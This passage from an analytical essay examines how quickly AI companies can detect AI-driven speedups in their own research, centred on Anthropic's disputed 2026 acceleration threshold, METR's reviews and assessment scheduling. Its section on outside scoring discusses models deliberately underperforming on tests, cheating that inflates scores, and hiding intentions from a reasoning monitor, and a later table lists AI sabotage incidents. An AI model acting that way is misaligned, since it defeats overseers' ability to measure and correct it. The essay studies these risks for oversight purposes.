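The formula also assumes that the company knows its old trend exactly and scores every model as soon as it starts using it. Even then, random errors would make about half of all real uplifts take longer than the calculated delay to reach two standard errors. A company that checks every month will also get occasional false alarms, and requiring three standard errors to avoid them would lengthen the delay in detecting a doubled pace to 6.8 months.

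Real data seem to be noisier than the example. After a year, the formula would estimate a doubled pace to within about 0.3 either way. Bot Mutiny gives METR's interval for Anthropic as 1.5 to 2.8, which is more than twice as wide, though it also rests on about a year of faster progress. Part of the difference comes from uncertainty about the old trend. With errors that large, a doubled pace would go unnoticed for about nine months.

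A company that knows its old trend line can detect a change in pace sooner by measuring how far its new models lie above that line, instead of fitting a separate line to them. If the pace changed without a sudden jump, this halves the standard error and cuts the delay in detecting a doubled pace to 3.3 months. But a one-off jump in capability would also put the new models above the old line, and people still disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent progress was such a jump.

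The 2024 speedup in AI progress suggests how long a change of pace can take to become clear. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, using data that ran to December 2025, 20 months later. Someone could have found the speedup earlier, but even with all those data its date remained uncertain, because METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

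### When models outgrow the tests

A test suite is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it. A model has to fail some tasks for the suite to set an upper limit on its time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, more than a year of progress separates the two. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real.

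The longest tasks are also a problem because METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next large step, was even harder to measure. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more (with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours), and only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long.

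Saturation appears in the formula as more noise, or a larger *σ*. At a doubled pace, tripling *σ* roughly doubles the detection delay, from 5.2 months to 10.8 months.

Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they take time to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long a task takes a person, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. An AI company could easily afford that. The bigger obstacle is that the task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up their jobs to do it. METR tested Mythos Preview in March, and its update with much longer tasks, which Newsroom America describes, came out in November. In those eight months, a company moving at twice the baseline pace would make as much progress as it would in 16 months at the baseline pace.

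Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less confidence in its assessment in its August risk report than it had before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

The long-run trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make a model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This is reassuring about the past few years, but it helps less in judging whether the pace has changed recently, because that evidence comes from the newest and noisiest scores.

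### Whether a steeper line means faster progress

Even a precisely measured slope can mislead if some points on the scale are harder to gain than others. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps that each represent the same amount of improvement. If each hour of time horizon represented the same amount of improvement, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would exceed all previous progress in AI.

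Using the logarithm of the time horizon avoids that absurdity but doesn't make the steps equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks. He found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond half an hour. If AI improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would therefore grow quickly between two minutes and half an hour, and progress would seem to accelerate. By Lee's figures, the leading models' time horizon went through most of this range as it rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. This may explain some of the acceleration in METR's time horizons in 2024.

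Lewis suspects that Epoch AI's index could share such distortions with time horizons, in which case the two do not confirm each other. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, although Epoch AI found that its conclusions about the 2024 acceleration held after correcting for this.

Scoring more models reduces random errors but doesn't correct a distorted scale. A company that doesn't want to believe it has sped up can therefore always cite possible distortion as a reason to wait. The distortion can also hide a real speedup if each further point becomes harder to gain just as AI starts to help with the research.

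### Models that outsiders cannot score

Outsiders have to wait until a company lets them test a model, and that wait adds directly to their detection delay. In the example, if they can score each model only two months after the company starts using it, they recognise a doubled pace after 7.2 months, but the company reaches its next threshold after six.

Even a score for the same model may not show how much the model helps inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than anyone outside. Some well-informed outsiders underestimated the speedup at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

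Models could also perform worse in tests than in real use. If every model lost the same number of points, the trend line would be lower but just as steep. An uplift could go unnoticed, however, if a model began to underperform when the pace rose. A doubled pace adds 3.5 extra points in three months, so a new model that scored 3.5 points too low would hide the uplift completely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one check for underperformance, in which an AI system reviewed the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also caught many cases of cheating, which can make scores too high. A model that could hide its intentions in its written reasoning might still pass this check.

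### What staff and logs can reveal

People inside a company can notice an uplift before it shows up in a trend line. If engineers suddenly produce more code, the company can see the increase in its logs at once and use a calculation like Kwa's to estimate the labour uplift. In its February progress report, METR (2026) mentioned that software can also analyse transcripts of coding agents' work to estimate how much time the agents saved.

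A company can also ask its employees how much a model has increased their output. In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was a fourfold increase, according to The Decoder. A survey like this takes days, while the index in the example would need 8.3 months to show a multiplier of 1.5.

The answers are quick but imprecise. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower than four. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, called a fourfold speedup very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in one. Under the rough assumptions from Cotra used earlier, a fourfold increase in labour gives a multiplier *m* of 1.5, so a threshold twelve baseline months away arrives after eight months. A twofold increase gives a multiplier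 of 1.2, and the threshold arrives after ten months. In either case, the company knows within weeks that its old schedule is wrong.

### Noticing an uplift and recognising a crossing

The objection is therefore largely right about people inside the company when the question is whether AI is speeding up their work. It is also fairly strong for thresholds that describe an ability, such as OpenAI's High level, because staff who use a model every day can judge how good an assistant it is, though they may disagree about borderline cases.

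It is much weaker for a threshold set at a particular pace. To recognise that progress has more than doubled, a company has to distinguish its pace from twice the old one, so the formula uses *m* − 2 instead of *m* − 1. At two and a half times the old pace, this takes 8.3 months in the example, and the company makes almost 21 baseline months of progress in that time. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in Anthropic's confidential risk report. With the example's noise, it would take about four and a half years to tell 1.97 from 2.

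Logs and surveys can't close that gap, because estimating the pace of progress from them involves errors far larger than 0.03. A company near such a threshold can know for months that it has a large uplift without knowing whether it has crossed it. How much lead time the company loses then depends on whether it starts preparing while still unsure.

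## A disputed crossing: Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Five days earlier, METR had concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed it by 15 July, although Anthropic's August assessment placed them just below it on that date. If they had crossed it, the August assessment was a real case of the kind of miss described in the earlier hypothetical examples. Whether they had crossed it depends partly on the threshold's exact wording, because one estimate of the speedup came within a few hundredths of the threshold.

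### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. It reasoned that AI able to significantly advance AI development could bring progress too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate in time. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher level required AI to progress as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

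The 2025 policy measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, with a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after the main training. Two years of such growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold gain. Anthropic's current example uses ninefold growth for an ordinary year, but it leaves out improvements made after training. The comparable 2025 figure is about twelvefold.

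A fixed historical baseline is fairly easy to check, but the 2025 calculation did not depend on why progress had sped up, so an enormous purchase of chips could have met the threshold. The two later versions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also require the pace of progress to double, but they add conditions about the cause and about what would happen next.

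| In force from | Pace to be doubled | AI's part in the speedup | Outlook if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 | Not part of the calculation | Not part of the calculation |
| April 2026 | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help | Plausibly substantial | Could lead to greater acceleration |
| July 2026 | That expected pace, and also the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant AI help | Plausibly substantial | Seems likely to lead to greater acceleration |

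Anthropic said its April revision was mostly a clarification, but acknowledged some substantive changes to this threshold to match what it had originally intended. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet by ruling out a steady pace kept up only by AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date that METR later examined. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, though a sceptic could suspect it of raising the threshold as its models got close. The company declared the stricter threshold met just four months after the change, which would be odd if it had wanted to avoid doing so.

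### February: far from full automation

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its rewritten policy. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest rating it gave to any of its four categories of catastrophic risk. Its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic considered it far from able to fully automate research. Its staff already used the model widely in research and in training other models.

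This argument addresses only one of the two ways to cross the threshold. A model can double the pace of progress well before it can replace a whole research staff, and METR's May review criticised Anthropic for overlooking that possibility. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because its own later tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

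METR's reasons for agreeing also concerned full automation, so its agreement is weak evidence about the pace of progress. According to METR's later analysis, Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising faster since October 2025. The faster pace therefore began about four months before the February report, although causes other than AI probably accounted for much of it at first.

METR recommended that Anthropic improve its staff survey and report other evidence that could give earlier warning. Anthropic planned changes to its public report in response to the first version of METR's review. METR covered the planned changes in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

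### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It described the company's position on 15 July, 30 days earlier. This was the longest gap the July policy revision allowed between a report's coverage date and its publication.

By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code for Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

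The new rating for automated research was "low", one step above February's "very low", although ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as unchanged. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but not as low as before. It also reports that Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one. The company did not plan to release this model but was not slowing its development work overall.

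In the confidential version, Anthropic had allowed for a factor above two, and METR took its figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because, although both phrases fit 1.97, a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. But according to Zinner, it believed that its models had been a key factor in keeping the pace up since then. Anthropic thus came close to conceding that the threshold's condition about AI's role had been met. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether the pace had doubled and whether it would keep rising.

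Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. He also notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, had not requested an outside review, although it had gained the power to do so in April. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's data.

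### November: METR's review and the prospectus

METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the models at that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two conclusions are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph in its prospectus:

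- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to recognise such an acceleration in time before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

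Investors may sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so companies have a reason to list every conceivable one. The first warning could therefore have been legal caution. But the addition of 2 November reports something that had already happened, so it is direct evidence that a developer can notice a speedup late. Anthropic did not state which speedup it meant, how late it noticed or whether AI had caused it.

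The company also warned investors that as Claude takes over more of its work, people might lose sight of parts of the development process and find them hard to understand or control. That would make a future acceleration harder to recognise.

Few people look for safety announcements in a share prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the 2 November version of the prospectus mainly for the company's quarterly results. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

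A day before that decision, Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The assessment concerned one model, while the declaration rested on the company's overall pace and the models it expected to build. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

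Cotra had gone further on 6 November, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Cotra's conclusion rests largely on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, so it is not evidence that the company had crossed the threshold by July.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, broadly agreed with METR in a post on X. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

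METR did not endorse that defence, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish's reply also left the question about July open, because if the exact size of the speedup is unknown, it could have been either 1.97 or 2.03.

### Had the July models crossed the line?

Suppose Anthropic's pace on 15 July really was 1.97 times its old one. Under the April wording, the company would have compared this with the pace it would have had without AI. If good ideas had become slightly harder to find, slowing unaided progress by 2%, AI would have slightly more than doubled the pace and the threshold would have been met. If new staff and better training methods had raised unaided progress by 10%, AI would have multiplied the pace by only 1.8. The July wording also requires Anthropic to double its fastest earlier pace, so 1.97 would have fallen just short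 in both cases.

The policy's wording also leaves room for disagreement about October. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace had doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. Read literally, the policy requires double the pace expected without AI, which would be 2.4 times the old rate. Cotra reads it more loosely and compares the current pace only with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra's reading seems closer to Anthropic's intention, because the literal one would make the policy's separate condition about causes almost redundant.

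It is also unclear whose earlier progress counts. Anthropic refers to the fastest sustained pace it has "observed", which could include progress at other companies. METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4, well below the threshold, when it includes those companies' models.

The case for a miss in August is stronger if it rests on what Anthropic expected. In November, Anthropic relied on a provision that lets it count an expected doubling, and it could have done the same in August. Its confidential central estimate of the speedup was already just under two, and the models it was developing would probably help more than the ones it had. But Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. Mowshowitz notes that in late September it still publicly claimed only a speedup of "at least" 1.5. METR has seen forecasts for future models that might settle the matter, but Anthropic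 redacted them.

Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic, who have seen more evidence than anyone else, lean against a crossing by 15 July. Their view deserves considerable weight, so a miss in August seems less likely than not, though still a serious possibility.

### What 113 days amount to

METR published its review 113 days, or 3.7 months, after 15 July. Anthropic had published its August report 30 days into that period, 83 days before the review. If the pace had doubled (*m* = 2), Anthropic made about 7.4 baseline months of progress over the whole period, 3.7 more than it would have made at the old rate.

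METR's review is only one possible end point for the detection delay.

| Possible moment of recognition | Days after 15 July | Progress at *m* = 2, in baseline months | Excess progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August: Anthropic's confidential report allows for a factor above two | 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 November: Anthropic tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold | 110 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 November: METR calls an earlier crossing plausible | 113 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
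| 10 November: Anthropic declares the threshold met | 118 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The first row is the most relevant for planning inside Anthropic. Once the company knew that its pace might have doubled, it had enough information to revise its schedule, whatever it called the result. For governments and the public, 5 November is the more relevant date, though they learned then only that a crossing was plausible.

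The starting date is uncertain too. Anthropic's report had a cut-off of 15 July, and nobody has identified that date as the day of a crossing. If the pace did not double until 1 October, the delay until Anthropic's declaration was 40 days, and the company made 2.6 baseline months of progress in that time. If it doubled before July, the delay was longer than any in the table.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold makes little difference to its lead time. Over 113 days, a company makes 7.1 baseline months of progress at 1.9 times the old pace, just below the threshold, and 7.8 at 2.1 times, just above it. The difference is about three weeks of progress at the old pace, and a schedule based on that pace would have been badly wrong in either case. The overall uncertainty about the pace matters much more. At 1.4 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made 5.2 baseline months of progress,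 only 1.5 more than at the old pace.

How much lead time remains depends on the next threshold. With the twelve-month gap used in earlier examples, Anthropic would have had 2.3 months left on 5 November. The obvious next threshold for AI research is the other half of Anthropic's own, a model that can replace its entire research staff. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. If that judgement is right, progress since July had not used up the gap. But the judgement covers only one model, and if the pace of progress has doubled or is rising, "not close" may still mean a fairly short time.

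### Preparation before the declaration

A late declaration leaves less time to prepare only if the company waits for it to start. Anthropic had at least one of its planned safeguards for this threshold ready before the declaration. That safeguard is an internal team or system that finds more ways around its models' protections than all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It completed the goal on 6 October, five weeks before declaring the threshold met.

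That achievement is narrow. The system tests the filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, but it doesn't help Anthropic notice whether its own models are behaving badly during research. Outside review, another planned safeguard, had also begun before the declaration. METR reviewed both of the year's reports on automated research.

Anthropic could, however, have lost up to 3.9 months of preparation on the larger projects, such as the comprehensive logging and the ambitious security research, if it held back people or money for them until November. If it had been funding them fully since the spring, it lost little or nothing.

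Anthropic's policy would probably not have required a slowdown in August, so a missed crossing would have left less time to prepare but would not have made the next threshold arrive sooner.

Anthropic might have avoided some of the dispute by acting on a lower threshold. Its policy has suggested since April that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. If such a threshold had required action at a speedup of 1.5, Anthropic's published estimate would have triggered it by late September, and no one would have needed to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

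### Which kind of miss it would be

If the July models had crossed the threshold, the miss was mainly a failure of disclosure. Anthropic had measured the speedup. It may have misread the result slightly, but it acknowledged in its confidential report that the true factor might be above two. It omitted this from the public version, and outsiders learned of it from METR twelve weeks later.

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold before its February report, the company itself would probably have missed it, given the flaws METR found in that assessment.

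## How often to assess when the rate of progress can change

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. That schedule may be frequent enough at a company's old pace of research but too infrequent once AI speeds up the research. The longest safe interval between assessments follows from the longest detection delay the company can tolerate, which is *G*/*m* − *R* if it continues at the new pace.

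### The longest safe interval

The worst time to cross a threshold is just after an assessment. The company then waits a whole interval, *T*, before it starts the next one. It needs another *A* months to run the tests, analyse the results and reach a decision, and only then starts on the safeguards, which take *R* months. All of this has to fit into the *G*/*m* months before the next threshold:

*T* + *A* + *R* ≤ *G*/*m*, so *T* ≤ *G*/*m* − *A* − *R*.

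The examples below assume a gap of twelve baseline months, one month of analysis and three months for the safeguards. One month of analysis is realistic. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this 25 days later, on 1 September.

| Multiplier *m* | Months to the next threshold | Longest safe interval |
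|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | 2 months |
| 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 0 months |

Doubling the pace of progress cuts the interval from eight months to two. The time to the next threshold halves from twelve months to six, but analysis and safeguards still take four months, so the interval shrinks by the full six months. In general, doubling the pace halves the interval and then removes another (*A* + *R*)/2, which is two months here. At three times the old pace, analysis and safeguards take up all the time before the next threshold.

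A company that exceeds the safe interval can still have its safeguards ready in time, because few crossings happen right after an assessment. Suppose the pace has doubled and a crossing is equally likely on any day. If the company assesses every six months, its safeguards are ready in time only if the crossing falls in the last two months before an assessment, which happens a third of the time. If it assesses every three months, they are ready two thirds of the time.

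The formula assumes that the next assessment finds the uplift. If the company wants to allow for one assessment missing it, two intervals have to fit into the same period, and the safe interval at a doubled pace drops to one month. Frequent assessments also need evidence that quickly reflects a change in pace. A benchmark trend that takes five months to reveal a doubled pace is of little use to a company that assesses every two months.

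### The pace to plan for

A company has to choose the interval between assessments before it knows how fast it will progress in that time. If it bases the interval on the last measured pace, the interval will be too long if progress speeds up.

Suppose the last assessment found no uplift, so the company schedules the next one for eight months later. The next day, its newest model crosses the threshold and doubles the pace of progress. The company passes the next threshold in month six, two months before the assessment begins. A smaller error can also make safeguards late. A company that measured a multiplier of 1.5 would wait four months before its next assessment. If the pace then rose to 2, its safeguards would be ready in month eight, two months after it passed the next threshold.

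In the formula, *m* must therefore be an upper bound on the average pace from the crossing to the next threshold. When the uplift compounds, this average can be well above the pace on the day of the crossing. In the earlier example, where the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles every twelve baseline months, the next threshold arrives after 4.3 months. Subtracting four months for analysis and safeguards leaves about ten days between assessments.

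An upper bound has to come from a forecast. Davidson suggested that labs predict their future pace under several conditions, such as an all-out effort to improve capabilities or a training run with ten times the computing power. A lab might predict that one planned run could triple the pace of its software progress and that a larger one could make it five times as fast. Before starting a run, the lab could then choose the interval between assessments.

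At the low end of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, the safe interval in the example is just over five months. At the high end it is zero, so no assessment schedule would be frequent enough, but the company has other options. If it builds the safeguards in advance, *R* is zero and the safe interval at a tripled pace is three months. It could also adopt the speed limit that Davidson proposed. If it committed not to exceed one and a half times its old pace, that limit would become the upper bound, and an interval of four months would be safe.

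### Counting progress instead of months

Instead of using the calendar, a company can run an assessment whenever its models have improved by a fixed amount, say *P* baseline months. At a multiplier of *m*, this takes *P*/*m* calendar months, so assessments become more frequent as progress speeds up. Replacing *T* with *P*/*m* in the formula gives

*P* ≤ *G* − *m*(*A* + *R*).

The adjustment only partly compensates for faster progress, because analysis and safeguards still take calendar time. A trigger set at eight baseline months of progress is safe at the old pace. If the pace doubles, the assessment starts after four months and the safeguards are ready in month eight, two months too late. That is still much better than starting the assessment in month eight.

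To be safe at any pace up to double the old one, the company needs a progress trigger of four baseline months. At its old pace, it will run an assessment every four months. A calendar schedule with the same protection would require one every two months, even in years when the pace didn't rise, so a progress trigger can halve the assessment work in those years.

This advantage depends on measuring progress promptly. If the company measures its progress every *u* months, it may reach the trigger just after a measurement and not find out for another *u* months. The limit then becomes

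*P* ≤ *G* − *m*(*A* + *R* + *u*).

At a doubled pace, measuring monthly lowers the safe trigger for a full assessment from four baseline months to two. Measuring every two months lowers it to zero, so the company has to run a full assessment after every measurement and is back to assessing every two months.

Measuring progress over a long period causes a similar delay. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to an earlier threshold based on a year's growth because, by the time a company's growth over the past year reached the threshold, its current pace would be even faster. Suppose the pace doubles overnight and stays there. Three months later, the past year includes 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace, only 25% more than before. The yearly figure doubles only after a full year, and by then the company has covered the example's gap twice.

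### The rules companies have set

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without a new training run.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar limit from three months to six. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late and reported that the extra days had improved them. Some of those evaluations still lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

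At the growth rates that Anthropic assumed at the time, effective compute rose almost twelvefold a year, excluding improvements made after the main training. A fourfold rise therefore took just under seven months. The six-month limit came first, so the fourfold trigger mattered only if progress sped up by more than about 12%. If the pace had doubled, the trigger would have required an evaluation after 3.4 months. The 2024 rule was therefore stricter than its six-month limit suggests, provided that Anthropic could measure effective compute promptly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* doubted that it could, because developers have to infer effective compute from noisy benchmarks.

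The 2023 policy also included a sixfold buffer. Evaluations were supposed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold that even a fourfold rise before the next evaluation would not take it past the threshold. Sixfold growth took almost nine months at the old pace. A company that starts its safeguards when it reaches the edge of such a buffer adds those months to its gap. In the example, this raises the safe interval from two months to more than six at a doubled pace, and from zero to almost three at a tripled pace.

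The buffer would have been the most useful part of the policy if it had worked. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not yet good enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. One set of its evaluations had not been designed to establish the buffer.

Version 3.4, the policy now in force, has no fourfold trigger. Its main timing rules are:

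- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier.
- It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.
- It publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.
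- When a report needs outside review, it asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it.

The rule on internal models could shorten the wait considerably, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, so they never begin if the company has missed the capability. The regular reports are the fallback in that case, and they can be far apart. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, with a coverage date of 15 July, so the next report could appear as late as 14 February 2027. If progress were twice as fast as the baseline, the seven months from 15 July to that date would bring as much progress as 14 months at the baseline rate. In 2026, METR's review and Anthropic's own declaration filled part of this gap.

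The table shows each of Anthropic's rules applied to the standard example, assuming that every assessment finds the uplift and that Anthropic measures effective compute without delay.

| Rule | Interval at *m* = 2 | Highest safe multiplier | Crossings recognised in time at *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: fourfold rise and every 3 months | 3 months | 1.7 | 67% |
| 2024: fourfold rise or 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.3 | 59% |
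| 2026: report every 3 months | 3 months | 1.7 | 67% |
| 2026: report every 6 months | 6 months | 1.2 | 33% |

None of these schedules is safe at a doubled pace, but all of them would be if the gap were 24 baseline months. The result is therefore a reason to worry about Anthropic's schedule, but it doesn't prove that the schedule is too slow.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which it may move when progress speeds up, serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer. If assessments are three months apart, an alert threshold has to be below the real threshold by at least three months of progress at the original pace. If the pace doubles, that gap has to be at least six months of progress at the original pace.

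OpenAI ties its tests to events. Under OpenAI's framework, these include:

- plans to release a frontier model
- a new AI agent, even one for internal use only, that is substantially more capable than earlier systems
- an unexpectedly large improvement from a minor update
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model, and designed them to keep up with more frequent releases. It also runs them on fairly small updates. In August, for instance, it checked two updated GPT-5.6 models and placed both below the High level for self-improvement. An internal advisory group can also ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or more expensive experiments.

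Under this system, a company that releases models faster also assesses them more often. The system also covers internal agents, which a company can use for research long before any release, but only once someone judges that an agent is a substantial advance. Per-model tests also fit poorly with the lagging half of OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns the pace of progress over several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this half is hardly falsifiable because a fivefold acceleration could fall within the measurement error.

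### What to measure between assessments

A company can avoid running full assessments all the time by tracking signals that are easier to measure and starting an assessment when they change. Davidson's schedule does this by combining measurements of software progress taken every two months with the test of research tasks described earlier.

If a model passed that test and the lab still decided to proceed after a controlled experiment, the lab would review the decision every month for six months, measuring its pace each time. It would also prepare a new test and pause if a model passed it. In the standard example, monthly reviews are frequent enough up to a multiplier of 2.4, while reviews every two months are frequent enough only up to 2.

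Chan and colleagues at GovAI propose a wider set of 14 metrics, based on experiments, surveys, daily operations and company-level data. They warn that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and recommend using several together. Some of the metrics would reveal a change in the rate of progress much sooner than others.

| Metric | What the company records | Value as an early signal |
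|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Reported productivity gains by type of task | Quick but imprecise |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, review and other work, from tracking software | Quick once the software exists, but raises privacy concerns |
| Use of computing power | Shares going to training, experiments and running models internally | A shift towards internal use suggests more automation |
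| AI permission lists | Actions AI systems may take with and without human approval | Easy to check whenever permissions change |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Measures progress directly, but a yearly figure reacts slowly |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Shows a need for more oversight, not a faster pace |

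Compute efficiency is the closest of these to *m*, but a yearly figure would be a poor trigger for an assessment. Permission lists are a weak measure of the pace of progress, but a company that has just allowed its models to start large experiments without approval has good reason to bring its next assessment forward. It would be sensible to use the quick signals to decide when to assess and the slower ones to check the result.

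Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report in confidence to governments some of these figures, including the use of computing power and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions. Governments could then see a change without waiting for a company to declare a threshold met.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could test a model sooner if companies used embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a company with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A test at that stage could not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Research uplift can also begin before release, so the same reasoning applies to it.

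Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions, but in its November assessment METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

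OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying models in training, evaluations and internal use to see whether they try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment.

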